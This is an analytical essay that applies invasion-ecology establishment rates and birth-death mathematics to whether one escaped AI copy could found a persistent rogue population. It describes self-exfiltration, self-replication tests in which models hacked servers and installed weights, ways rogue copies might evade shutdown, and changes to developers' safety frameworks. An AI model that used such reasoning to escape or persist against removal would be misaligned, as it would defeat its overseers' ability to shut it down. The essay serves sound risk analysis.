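# Does one escaped AI copy suffice to establish a persistent rogue population?

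## Escape and establishment are different events

An AI system escapes when a copy of it starts running on a computer that nobody responsible for the system controls. AI companies and safety researchers consider this one of the ways people could lose control of AI. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described a threat of "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Some researchers go further and think a single escape would be irreversible. They reason that a program that can copy itself once can do so again, so one copy would grow into a population that persists.

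Invasion ecology, the study of species introduced to new places, treats arriving and persisting as separate events with separate causes. Ships, aircraft and the pet trade carry animals and plants beyond their native range, where some die out and others found populations that outlast every attempt to remove them. The question here is whether the same separation holds for AI, or whether one escaped copy is enough.

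### What a copy consists of

A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. They are stored as ordinary files, which a computer can copy like any other, but the files are large. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized Chinese model, at about 119 gigabytes.

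The files do nothing until a person or a program loads the weights into the memory of suitable processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs), and starts the software that computes the model's answers. An agent, which is a model that acts as well as answers, also needs a prompt that states its task and a harness, which is a program that passes the model's outputs to tools such as a command line and feeds the results back. A self-replicating agent of the kind that Air and colleagues tested copies its weights, harness and prompt to each new machine. The computer or group of computers that runs a copy is its host machine. The 119-gigabyte model ran on a host machine with two data-centre GPUs.

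A rogue copy is a running instance of an AI system that no authorised person controls. Self-exfiltration means that an AI system copies its own weights to a machine its developer does not control. Breaking out of a test environment is a smaller feat, and news reports easily blur the two. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *But have the weights left the server*, a post written after that attack, demanded that OpenAI demonstrate that no copy of the model was still running elsewhere. Commenters thought such a copy unlikely because the server that computes a model's answers, the server that runs the agent's loop and the server that executes its commands are probably different computers. An agent can break out of the last without touching the weights on the first. The author replied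 that "unlikely" was no substitute for a demonstration. The demand seems reasonable, but the commenters' point about architecture still holds.

### Three kinds of rogue lineage

A founder is an individual from which a new population descends, and a lineage is a founder and its descendants. Rogue AI lineages could take at least three forms, which differ in what has to move and who can stop them.

In a stolen-weight lineage, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) runs its own exfiltrated weights. The developer keeps those weights secret, so the model has to get them past the developer's security. It then has to find hardware big enough to run them, which for the most capable models may mean specialised equipment.

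Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a rogue lineage of one can start without stolen weights. The first copy can be an agent whose operator lost control of it, or one that somebody released on purpose. Its descendants run on machines they find, for instance by breaking into them, as Qwen models did on deliberately vulnerable servers in tests by Air and colleagues. Even if every running copy is removed, the weights remain as easy to download as before. A frontier model can also start an open-weight lineage. In the same tests, Claude and GPT models, which had no access to their own weights, installed Qwen's on the target machine.

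A rented-intelligence lineage copies only the harness and the prompt, which are a small program and some text, so it is the lightest form to copy. Each copy sends its requests to a provider's servers through an account, and the weights stay where they were. One commenter on *But have the weights left the server* argued that such an agent needs only valid credentials to keep going, so asking only whether the weights have left may miss an escape. The provider can shut off a copy by closing its account, an off switch that the other two forms lack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product based on this principle, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which stops an agent by blocking its credentials.

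### The stages of an invasion

Invasion biologists commonly divide the process into four stages. An organism has to pass each one to reach the next and can fail at any of them.

| Stage | A species | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | A ship takes up mussel larvae with its ballast water and carries them out of their native range. | The weights, or only the harness and prompt, leave the machines on which authorised people run them. |
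| Introduction | The ship discharges live larvae in a harbour where the species did not live. | A copy starts working on a host machine, and no authorised person controls it. |
| Establishment | The mussels breed and sustain their numbers without further arrivals. | The copies replace the copies they lose, without further escapes. |
| Spread | The mussels colonise other harbours and rivers. | The copies take hold on the machines of other owners, in other networks and countries. |

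Self-exfiltration completes only the transport stage of this scheme. Weights on a disk without GPUs lack the hardware to run. Introduction happens when the copy first runs, and most tests of AI self-copying stop at about that point. Air and colleagues counted a trial as a success once the new copy answered requests. They also let copies make further copies across several machines, but nobody was trying to track those copies down, so the results are evidence about reproduction and only weak evidence about survival.

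"Once is enough" is a claim about the step from introduction to establishment, starting from one founder. Ecologists have terms for the factors that determine whether a population makes that step, and most of them also apply to escaped AI copies.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of offspring (for an AI, new working copies) that one individual produces before it dies or is removed. A population with R below 1 shrinks. An R above 1 allows growth but does not guarantee it, because some individuals produce far fewer offspring than the average. Suppose defenders remove half of all copies before they replicate, and each remaining copy makes four more. R is then 2, but a lone founder still leaves no descendants half the time. Such chance differences between individuals are called demographic stochasticity, and they matter most when numbers are small. Environmental stochasticity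 is chance that affects every individual in a place at once, such as a hard winter or a software patch that closes the one hole through which all the copies were spreading.

Small populations may also grow more slowly per individual, as when scattered animals fail to find mates. This is called an Allee effect, and a strong one creates a threshold size below which the population shrinks. Propagule pressure is the total number of individuals introduced, which depends on how many arrive each time and how many times they arrive. One escaped copy is the lowest possible propagule pressure.

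### What "persistent" has to mean

Here, a persistent population is one that replaces its losses for a stated period despite attempts to remove it. Without a definition, the claim that a rogue population would persist is hard to disprove, because any copy still running somewhere seems to confirm it.

The period has to be fixed in advance. One year is a reasonable default, since it leaves time for bills to fall due, stolen credentials to expire, owners to patch or replace their machines, and defenders to organise at least one serious takedown. Replacing losses means that the population makes the new copies itself. A single instance that runs for a year on a forgotten server has survived, but it has not established a population. A population sustained by fresh escapes doesn't qualify either, because it would end if the escapes stopped. Somebody must also have tried to remove the copies. If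 nobody has looked for them, their survival doesn't show that the population can withstand removal, however long it has lasted.

The opposite outcome is eradication, the removal of every individual, so that the population cannot regrow without a new introduction. Defenders who fail to eradicate a population might still hold it to a dozen copies for years. That population would be persistent by this definition, but it might also be fairly harmless.

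### The case that once is enough

The strongest argument that one escaped copy is enough starts from how easy copying is. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher whose essay is excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, called exfiltration "likely impossible to reverse". The model or anyone else can easily make copies and backups, and it is very hard to find and secure them all. Even a developer that knows exactly where a copy is running might depend on the machine's owner to secure it, and the owner may not respond.

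Air and colleagues argue that nobody can contain a self-spreading agent at a single place, because defenders have to disable every copy, and the copies sit on machines with many different owners. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes a starker warning from Jeffrey Ladish, one of Air's co-authors and the director of Palisade Research, the group behind their paper. Ladish said the world is rapidly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", since it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

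The fullest argument that an escaped agent could establish itself is in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, an essay from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. It argues that if a GPU costs a dollar an hour and an agent can steadily earn a dollar an hour, the agent covers its own running costs, and any extra income pays for more copies. Growth is then exponential until something limits it, and even after a plateau the agents would resemble an endemic virus. The essay also argues that attempts to remove them would fail. The original weights would be on file-sharing networks, where nobody can delete them. Switching off the internet would cut cities off from their food supply. Restarting every cloud provider would not be enough either, because people could launch the model again, or a copy could lie dormant on a local computer, and the agent "only needs to persist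 in one place to spread again".

Fiction about AI takeover mostly assumes that an AI that escapes can establish itself. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares four scenarios in which AI systems get loose on the internet, and in its retelling of the plots, no escaped AI fails because it lacks machines or money. The escaped systems in one scenario are weak and affect the world less than those in the other three.

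### The case that an escaped copy is weak

The first reply printed under the Paris essay rejects the threat model for any AI short of superintelligence. Rogue copies would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off efforts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool law enforcement. Leike also thinks an escaped model would probably fall behind newer ones and lose influence, and that it might settle for covering its cloud bills, for example through crime.

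Another commenter argues that before any rogue agent can support itself, companies will be running agents that do the same work legally, and will add more as long as the work is profitable. That competition will lower the price of AI services or raise the price of computing until the two are equal, leaving no profit for a rogue copy that has to rent its hardware.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist whom Landymore also quotes, doubts that copies would get far enough to have such problems. Sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine is very noticeable, and he thinks even a medium level of monitoring would make the test results look much less frightening. Air and colleagues answer that large model transfers are routine in machine-learning facilities. Both claims can be true, because they can apply to different networks.

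Not all of these objections address the claim. A rogue population that falls behind the frontier can do less, but it can persist even if it is stale and marginal, and Leike himself holds both that the escape is irreversible and that the model goes stale. The argument from prices bears on persistence only for copies that pay for their computing, because a copy on a stolen machine has no bill. O'Reilly's objection is the most direct of the three because it concerns whether R can exceed 1.

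### Three readings of the claim

"One escape is enough" can mean that one escape *can* found a persistent population, that it *probably* will, or that it *certainly* will. If p is the chance that a single introduction of one working copy leads to a persistent population, the first meaning requires only that p be above zero, and the second that p be above one half. The third requires p to be so close to 1 that planners can treat escape and establishment as the same event.

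The readings call for different policies. If establishment is certain, all the effort should go into preventing the first escape, and a second escape hardly matters. If establishment is only possible, each further escape adds to the risk, and a quick response to the first is valuable.

Few if any of the people who make this argument claim that any escaped copy at all would establish a rogue population. Leike's "likely" applies to recovering every copy of the files, not to a population of running copies. Ladish warns about a future AI that could copy itself to thousands of computers, which requires much more capability than getting one copy out. The Paris essay applies its point of no return only to agents that can earn enough to keep running and adapt to avoid shutdown. Even for those agents, it puts the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60 per cent, and it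 expects that society could stop early, clumsy versions if they caused enough disruption. The stronger claim tends to be assumed without being stated, when a threat model draws an arrow from "escape" to "rogue population" and gives it no probability.

### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that tie a model's release to its capabilities. A capability "gates" release if a model that has it can't be released until stronger safeguards are in place. Autonomous replication once gated release at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it no longer does at either company.

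Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. It placed a model with various precursors of autonomous replication in ASL-3, a tier that required stricter safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require ASL-3. A critic in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company had not explained the change. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the same revision, the old policy had also aimed at "containment", which covers both self-exfiltration by the model and theft, while the new one mentioned only security. Air and colleagues report that Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), drops replication from the ASL-3 capability thresholds.

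The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered replication in a category called Model Autonomy, and allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The 2025 version split up that category and made "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" a research category, which OpenAI studies but does not use to hold back a release. OpenAI's stated reason was that the threat models were not yet mature enough. It did not report finding that escaped copies would die out, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists, under loss of control, the inability to shut down a model.

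Part of the explanation may be why developers began testing for replication. The sceptical reply to the Paris essay argues that they adopted it mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers, and that people later mistook it for a threat in its own right. However, one of the five criteria in OpenAI's framework for a capability that gates release is that its severe harms be either immediate or without a feasible remedy. The biology is relevant to the second alternative, because whether a rogue population would meet it depends on how often a lone founder succeeds and how often defenders manage to remove the population it founds.

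## How often introduced species establish

Ecologists' best-known estimate is the tens rule, which says that about one in ten introduced species establishes. Mark Williamson, a biologist at the University of York, developed the rule from the 1980s onwards, at first with K. C. Brown in an analysis of British invasions. Later studies found much higher rates for most groups of animals. However, many of these are rates per species, and a species may have had many chances to establish, whereas the claim about AI concerns a single chance.

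### The tens rule

Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) describe the rule in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*. About 10 per cent of the species that people transport beyond their native range escape or are released into the wild. About 10 per cent of those establish, and about 10 per cent of the established species become invasive, meaning that they spread widely or become pests. Out of 1,000 transported species, 100 would reach the wild, ten would establish and one would become invasive. An escaped AI copy that is already running is comparable to one of the 100 species that reach the wild, so the relevant figure is the share of those that establish.

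Under the tens rule, about 10 per cent of introduced species establish. Williamson suggested a range of 5 to 20 per cent for "about 10", so a study that finds 20 per cent still counts as support for the rule.

The evidence for the rule was thin, and it is a weak basis for applying the rule to birds, insects or anything else. It came mainly from small sets of British and Australian plants, according to *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024). Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek, in a chapter of *Invasion Biology* (Jeschke and Heger, 2018), call the rule "a sort of zombie idea" and object that no model or argument led to the figure of 10 per cent. They say its proponents simply picked it because they thought most non-native species fail at some stage. The rule was still the seventh best known of 33 invasion hypotheses in a survey of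 more than 350 experts.

### Tests on animals and plants

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, checked whether each freshwater fish, mammal and bird native to either continent had reached the other, established there and spread. Because they started from all native species rather than from known invaders, they could also measure how many reached the other continent, which was only about 5 per cent in either direction. Of those, about half established, and about half of the established species spread.

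Multiplying the last two steps gives a 25 per cent chance that an introduced vertebrate becomes invasive, compared with 1 per cent under the tens rule. The Cary Institute, the ecological research centre where Strayer worked, pointed out that the 1 per cent figure dominated risk assessments although it came from plants. The rates were similar in both directions, so the result does not depend on European animals being unusually good invaders. However, the establishment rate is based on only about 120 species, or 5 per cent of the full list of 2,362.

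Other researchers found similar or higher rates. Jeschke (2008) extended the analysis of mammals and birds to the whole world in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*. Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012) collected records of both failed and successful introductions in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*. *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* used a United Nations database to track species introduced to six countries.

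| Group | Data | Share that established | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, mammals and birds moved between Europe and North America | About 5% of 2,362 native species | About 50% | Jeschke and Strayer |
| Mammals, worldwide | Average across islands and continents | 79% | Jeschke |
| Birds, worldwide | Average across islands and continents | 50% | Jeschke |
| Amphibians, worldwide | 371 records, 161 species, 55 locations | 67% | Ferreira and colleagues |
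| Reptiles, worldwide | 1,201 records, 469 species, 116 locations | 62% | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Aquatic species in six European countries | 123 species | 63% | *Introduction pathways and establishment rates* |

All of these groups established at rates far above 10 per cent. A single figure also can't capture how the rates vary. Reptiles, for example, established more often on islands than on continents, while the size of the island or continent made no significant difference for mammals and birds.

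Jeschke and Pyšek pooled 102 tests of the tens rule from 65 publications and found that, on average, more than 40 per cent of introduced species established. Most tests of the rule concern vertebrates, which do better than other groups, so this average is skewed upwards. Averaged across all three steps of the rule, 51 per cent of vertebrates, 24 per cent of plants and 23 per cent of invertebrates passed a given step. These figures are therefore not establishment rates, and the one for invertebrates is based on only eight tests. Jeschke and Pyšek propose replacing the tens rule with a 50 per cent rule for vertebrates and a 25 per cent rule for everything else, though they concede that the new rules, like the old one, have no theoretical basis.

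The old figure may be about right for insects introduced by accident. A report from the US National Academies estimates that only about 10 per cent of non-native insect species introduced to a new range establish. Thousands of plant-eating insects reach the United States every year, and few of them start a population.

The largest recent study of plants measured a later step, the share of established species that become invasive. Pfadenhauer and Bradley compiled 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (NE CASC, 2024), a summary from the US research centre both authors work with, gives a worldwide average of 17 to 25 per cent, and a range from 7.2 per cent on some continental mainlands to 33 per cent on tropical islands. People cite the study as a refutation of the tens rule, which it is for the step from established to invasive. But it can't show how often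 introduced plants fail to establish, because every plant in it had already done so. The equivalent for AI would be the share of persistent rogue populations that go on to do serious harm.

### Insects released on purpose

Biological control provides better data on failure. Researchers import one of a pest's natural enemies, known as an agent, and release it in the hope that it will establish and control the pest. They record what they released and where, and they have a reason to go back and look for it. In 1890, for instance, Egypt imported an Australian ladybird to fight an insect damaging its citrus trees. The ladybird established and controlled the pest completely.

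BIOCAT, a worldwide catalogue of insects released to control insect pests, lists 6,158 introductions up to 2010, of which 2,007 (32.6 per cent) led to establishment. The share rose steadily from the 1950s and passed one half in the 1990s, as researchers put more effort into each release.

Biological control agents released against weeds have established more often. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,555 releases in 90 countries up to 2012, of which 982 (63.2 per cent) established. The share was 37.5 per cent before 1900 and has stayed between about 54 and 77 per cent since then.

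Specialists choose insects for biological control that they expect to survive, and then help them survive. The National Academies estimate that about 33 per cent of these insects establish, compared with the 10 per cent estimate for introduced insects in general. If both estimates are right, selection and care roughly triple the establishment rate, but about two-thirds of the selected insects still fail to establish.

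Where an agent is released and what it finds to eat there also affect whether it establishes. In *Classical biological control against insect pests in Europe, North Africa, and the Middle East*, Seehausen, Afonso and colleagues (2021) added details about agents, pests and host plants to BIOCAT's 780 entries for that region. Agents established in 47.2 per cent of introductions against pests of woody plants, but in only 19.5 per cent of those against pests of herbaceous plants. One possible reason is that trees, unlike crops, stay in place from year to year and so give an agent more time to settle. In Corsica 10 of 11 introductions succeeded, while in the former Yugoslavia none of 21 did. In a statistical model that included these factors, predators were less likely to establish than parasitoids (insects whose young develop in or on a host and kill it).

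BIOCAT has its own weaknesses. It counts an introduction as established only if there is a record of permanent establishment, so one that nobody followed up counts as a failure, and the true rate may be higher than 32.6 per cent. Each "introduction" also represents a country's decision to begin releasing a given agent in a given year, and can cover many releases of many insects.

### Failures that nobody recorded

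Outside biological control, the bias is usually toward overstating how often introduced species establish, because failures are easier to miss. A few caged birds that are released and die over the winter may leave no record, whereas naturalists will notice them for decades if they multiply.

*Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff, 2012) compares data on introduced birds in those two places with data from an earlier study. It concludes that failed introductions missing from the data had inflated the published rates of both establishment and becoming invasive. The paper continues a dispute over Jeschke's 2008 figures, to which two of its authors had objected in 2009. Williamson was defending his own rule, but the argument is sound, and Jeschke and Pyšek accept that the number of failed introductions is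 often unknown.

Unrecorded failures make the rate of establishment look higher than it is. Suppose the records for a group show 50 species that established and 50 that failed, a rate of 50 per cent. For the true rate to be 10 per cent, 500 species must have been introduced, of which 400 failed unrecorded. That is eight unrecorded failures for every recorded one. For a group with a recorded rate of 79 per cent, like mammals, a true rate of 10 per cent would require about 33 unrecorded failures for every recorded one. This seems implausible, since failures are best known for mammals and birds. A ratio of eight to one would not be surprising for small insects that arrive unseen in cargo.

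The data on amphibians and reptiles offer weak evidence of the bias. Ferreira and colleagues looked separately at Europe and North America, where they presumed the records were good, and found establishment rates that were lower than worldwide but still above 10 per cent. Either better records of failure or a harsher climate would produce that pattern. Unrecorded failures probably explain some, but probably not most, of the gap between the tens rule and the later studies of vertebrates.

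A tally of escaped AI copies would also undercount failures, because people may never notice a copy that crashes after an hour on an unsuitable machine, while one that spreads to a thousand machines will make the news.

### Rates per species and rates per introduction

Suppose ships bring a beetle to a country 20 times and it establishes once. The success rate is 100 per cent if we count species (one out of one) but 5 per cent if we count introductions (one out of 20). If ten such species arrive 20 times each and five of them establish once each, the rate is 50 per cent per species and 2.5 per cent per introduction (five out of 200).

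A formula links the two rates if every introduction has the same chance of success, q, and the outcomes are independent. A species then fails n times in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that it establishes at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5 per cent and twenty introductions, this is 64 per cent. The formula can also be solved for q, and the table shows which values would produce a rate of 50 per cent per species.

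| Introductions of each species | Chance per introduction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 3.4% |
| 50 | 1.4% |

A 50 per cent rate for birds or transatlantic vertebrates could therefore reflect anything from an even chance of establishment per introduction to a very small one. Calculating the chance per introduction would require knowing how often people introduced each species, and Jeschke notes that this information was not available worldwide.

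Rates per species also depend on when and where researchers count. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that repeating a count from the 1990s with the same species will give a higher rate today, because there have been more introductions since and few of the established species will have died out. They also note that a species introduced many times to both Liechtenstein and the United States is more likely to find a suitable place in the United States, because it is larger. Neither effect is evidence of how robust a given group of arrivals is.

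In practice the outcomes are not independent, as data from biological control show. Of the 468 agent species in the weed catalogue, 332 (70.9 per cent) established at least once, a rate only slightly higher than the 63.2 per cent for individual releases. There were about 3.3 releases per species, so if releases were independent and had equal chances of success, up to 96 per cent of species could have established. The actual rate is lower partly because some species had many more releases than others, and probably also because repeated releases of one species tend to succeed or fail together.

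In an extreme example from Seehausen and colleagues, Europeans introduced a North American stink bug 19 times to control the Colorado potato beetle, and it never established a population.

In Seehausen and colleagues' full data set, biological control agents established in 41.8 per cent of introductions, but in only 31.7 per cent of the 416 combinations of one agent with one pest. The rate per introduction can be higher when people repeat what works. If a wasp establishes in nine countries out of ten, and three other agents are each tried once and fail, the rate per introduction is nine out of 13, or 69 per cent, but only one agent in four succeeds. Seehausen and colleagues found that success rose with the number of introductions, and they mention this habit as one possible explanation. Other possible explanations are that repeated introductions bring more genetic variety, or reach more places,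 one of which may suit the agent. The success rate therefore depends on whether it is counted per introduction or per combination, but the rate per introduction is not always the higher one.

Even the method of averaging changes the establishment rates for amphibians and reptiles. Ferreira and colleagues report means of 67 per cent for amphibians and 62 per cent for reptiles, but dividing their successful records by all their records gives 56 per cent (206 of 371) and 47 per cent (560 of 1,201). The published means probably give a place or species with few records as much weight as one with many.

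The rate of establishment per introduction is the relevant one for the claim that one escape is enough. The rate per species corresponds to the chance that a given AI model ever establishes a population, counting all its escapes, which matters to a developer or government that expects repeated leaks. If failures share a cause, such as weights too large for any machine the copies can reach, further escapes add less risk than they would if their outcomes were independent. Even the rate per introduction is probably too high for a single escaped copy, because people seldom release one animal at a time and larger groups of founders tend to establish more often.

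### What carries over to AI

In the 1990s, biologists including Williamson applied the tens rule to genetically modified organisms. Applying any of these rates to software would be harder to justify, because software is not an organism. Choosing mammals as the comparison instead of accidentally introduced insects would raise the estimate from about 10 to 79 per cent, and there is no biological reason to choose either. Economic models of whether border controls are worth their cost are sensitive to the chance that an arriving species gets through, and a model of how much to spend on preventing AI escapes would have the same weakness.

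The causes of the variation, such as deliberate selection, are more useful because we can ask whether they apply to an AI system. Someone who deliberately releases an open-weight agent can choose a model that fits the available hardware and pay for its first month, much as a biological control researcher picks an insect that suits the climate. An agent that escapes from a test has no such help, so its chances should be lower, but we can't infer how much lower from the threefold difference between selected and other insects.

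Establishment also depends on how well the arriving species suits the place. Insects released against an orchard pest had very different prospects from those released against a potato pest. For a copy of a large model, the corresponding difference is whether the host machine has enough GPU memory.

Association with people also helps. In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2006) tested twenty possible influences on invasion success in the same 2,362 species. The two strongest were propagule pressure and whether the animal was a pet, a farm animal or one that lives around people. AI agents that do paid work for people who don't ask questions might benefit similarly, but would also be easier to find.

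Fertakos and Bradley (2024) found that the history of US plant sales explains which ornamental plants established but not which became invasive. Sales history shows how much of a species people introduced and for how long. The factors that allow a rogue AI population to start may likewise differ from those that make it dangerous.

These rates are compatible with reading "one escape is enough" as the claim that one introduction *can* found a population, but they don't support the claim that it *certainly* will. Even when specialists chose the species, picked the site and wanted it to survive, establishment failed in more than a third of releases against weeds and, by BIOCAT's count, in about two-thirds of introductions against insect pests.

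## How the number of founders changes the odds

Most of the success rates for introduced species are for groups of founders, but an escaped AI copy may start alone. Probability theory gives a formula for how much having fewer founders lowers the odds of establishing a population. Ecologists have tested the formula against experiments and historical records of bird releases, which only partly support it.

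### The formula for a lone founder

In the simplest model, every individual reproduces at a constant rate b and dies at a constant rate d, however many others there are. For AI copies, b would be the rate at which a working copy starts new ones, and d the rate at which copies crash, run out of money or lose their host machines. Tavaré (2025), in *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics*, credits the early work on this model to the mathematicians William Feller and David Kendall.

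Call x the chance that the lineage of one founder eventually dies out. The first thing that happens to the founder is either its death, with probability d/(b + d), or a birth, with probability b/(b + d). If it dies, the lineage is over. If it reproduces, there are two individuals, and the lineage dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability x². So:

x = d/(b + d) + (b/(b + d)) · x²

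This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = d/b, and the smaller one is the right one. If b is no larger than d, extinction is certain. If b is larger, a lone founder's lineage dies out with probability d/b. A population with n founders dies out only if all n lines do, so:

chance of establishment = 1 − (d/b)ⁿ if b is greater than d, and 0 otherwise

An individual lives for 1/d on average and has b offspring per unit of time, so the reproduction number R in this model is b/d.

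| R | 1 founder | 2 founders | 5 founders | 10 founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.05 | 5% | 9% | 22% | 39% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of founders matters most when R is only a little above 1. An AI escape may involve more than one founder. If an agent starts ten copies on ten outside machines before anyone notices, its chance of establishing a persistent population at R = 1.2 is 84 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a single copy.

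In this model, a lone founder is more likely to succeed than fail only if R is above 2. A 90 per cent chance of success requires an R of 10, and a 99 per cent chance requires an R of 100. Planners who treat escape and establishment as the same event are therefore assuming that each copy starts about a hundred working copies before it is stopped. Software that nobody is looking for might be able to do that.

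### Why growth on average is not enough

*On the stochastic engine of transmittable diseases in exponentially growing populations* (2021) shows that a population's expected size can grow exponentially while its chance of eventual extinction stays at (d/b)ⁿ, where b is the birth rate, d is the death rate and n is the number of founders. At R = 1.2, a single founder therefore has a five-in-six chance of leaving no lasting lineage, even though the population grows on average.

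Suppose a rogue copy lasts a week on average and makes an average of 1.2 new copies in that time. After 26 weeks, lineages that began with one copy have about 180 copies on average. But about 83 per cent of these lineages have died out, and the survivors average about 1,100 copies each, so almost no lineage is close to the overall average.

Most failures come early. With the same numbers, Tavaré's formula for extinction by a given date implies that 48 per cent of lineages die out within a week and 73 per cent within four weeks. A lineage that survives ten weeks has an 89 per cent chance of never dying out. A copy that has just escaped therefore has much worse odds than one that has been loose for months, even if the two are identical.

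A lineage can also become fairly large by luck alone. Curtis, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Probability, parameters, and duration of immigration and extinction in microbial communities*, use the gambler's ruin formula, which gives the chance that a population starting with n individuals reaches a size N before it dies out:

chance of reaching N = (1 − (d/b)ⁿ) / (1 − (d/b)ᴺ)

If births and deaths balance exactly, n founders have an n/N chance of reaching a population of N. One founder in a hundred would reach a population of 100, although every lineage would eventually die out. Finding 100 rogue copies would therefore not prove that R was above 1, particularly if there had been many escapes. Large populations become much less likely when deaths outnumber births. If deaths are 5 per cent more frequent than births, a lone founder has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 20, and Curtis and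 colleagues put its chance of reaching 1,000 below one in 10²¹.

They also apply the formula to infections. A dose of about a million *Salmonella* bacteria makes half of the people who swallow it ill. If each bacterium acts independently, as microbiologists have long hypothesised, a single one can start an infection, but its chance of doing so is about one in 1.4 million. Knowing that one bacterium can be enough is therefore almost no help to a doctor in judging the risk.

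### Uneven offspring

Two populations with the same R can have very different chances of survival if a few individuals produce most of the offspring in one of them. In the earlier example, where defenders remove half of all copies before they replicate, R is 2, but 54 per cent of lone founders eventually fail. Half are removed before they replicate, and the lineages of some others die out later.

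Epidemiologists commonly describe unevenness with the negative binomial distribution. It has a dispersion parameter, call it s, which is small when a few individuals do most of the reproducing. The chance x that a lone founder's lineage dies out is then the smallest solution of:

x = (1 + R(1 − x)/s)^(−s)

Setting s to 1 gives the simple birth-death model again. A very large s means that all individuals have the same prospects and their outcomes differ only by luck. The table shows how much the value of s matters.

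| Dispersion | Individuals without offspring at R = 2 | Lone founder succeeds at R = 1.2 | At R = 2 | At R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large s (equal prospects) | 14% | 31% | 80% | 99% |
| s = 1 (birth-death model) | 33% | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| s = 0.5 | 45% | 11% | 36% | 63% |
| s = 0.1 | 74% | 3% | 11% | 22% |

A founder with an R of 5 and very uneven offspring numbers is thus less likely to establish a persistent population than a founder with an R of 2 in the birth-death model. The table also shows that an R of 5 is enough for a 99 per cent chance if all individuals have equal prospects, so an R of 100 is not always required.

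Low values of s are common in real epidemics. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* compared imported and local case counts across countries early in the pandemic. For an R between 2 and 3, it estimated the dispersion parameter at about 0.1, meaning that roughly 10 per cent of infected people may have caused 80 per cent of the spread. With an R of 2.5, one infected traveller would then start a lasting outbreak only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent in the birth-death model. The exact value of the dispersion parameter is uncertain. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a review in which 21 of 26 studies found significant unevenness, with estimates from 0.01 to 0.72.

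AI copies could easily vary this much in how many further copies they start. A copy on a poorly protected cluster of GPU servers might start dozens, while most copies sit on machines from which they can reach no other suitable machine. Even a good estimate of R would then overstate a lone founder's chances, unless it came with an estimate of how many copies start none. But the few lineages that survived would grow faster than R suggests, because the same average growth would be concentrated in fewer of them.

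### Bad luck that hits every founder

The formula 1 − (d/b)ⁿ assumes that founders fail independently, which is true under demographic stochasticity but not under environmental stochasticity. *Temporal autocorrelation in host density increases establishment success of parasitoids* describes two ways that environmental variation raises the risk of extinction. A storm, drought or fire can wipe out a whole population almost instantly, and milder changes shift death rates and fertility across the whole population at once.

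Additional founders offer little protection against conditions that would make them all fail. If a species has an R of 2 in half of all places and below 1 in the other half, a lone founder in a random place succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Ten founders introduced together succeed almost 50 per cent of the time, and adding more can't raise the odds above 50 per cent.

The formula also assumes unlimited room to grow. In a limited habitat, growth slows as the population fills it, and *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) shows that competition then makes eventual extinction inevitable. But extinction can take a very long time. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) explains that the average time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of individuals the habitat can support.

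So a founder has to survive the dangerous early phase, and the established population then faces a lower, steady risk. *Establishment probability in newly founded populations*, which models animals that arrive in packs of eight, separates the two in one formula:

chance of extinction by time t = 1 − c · e^(−ωt)

Here c reflects the initial state of the population, and is below 1 if the population may die out before it is established. Once established, the population faces a steady risk of dying out, ω. If c is 17 per cent and an established population lasts ten years on average, the chance that a lone founder's lineage is alive after one year is about 15 per cent. Almost all of the risk in that year comes from the early phase, so a one-year test of persistence mostly measures whether the founder got through it.

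### Repeated escapes

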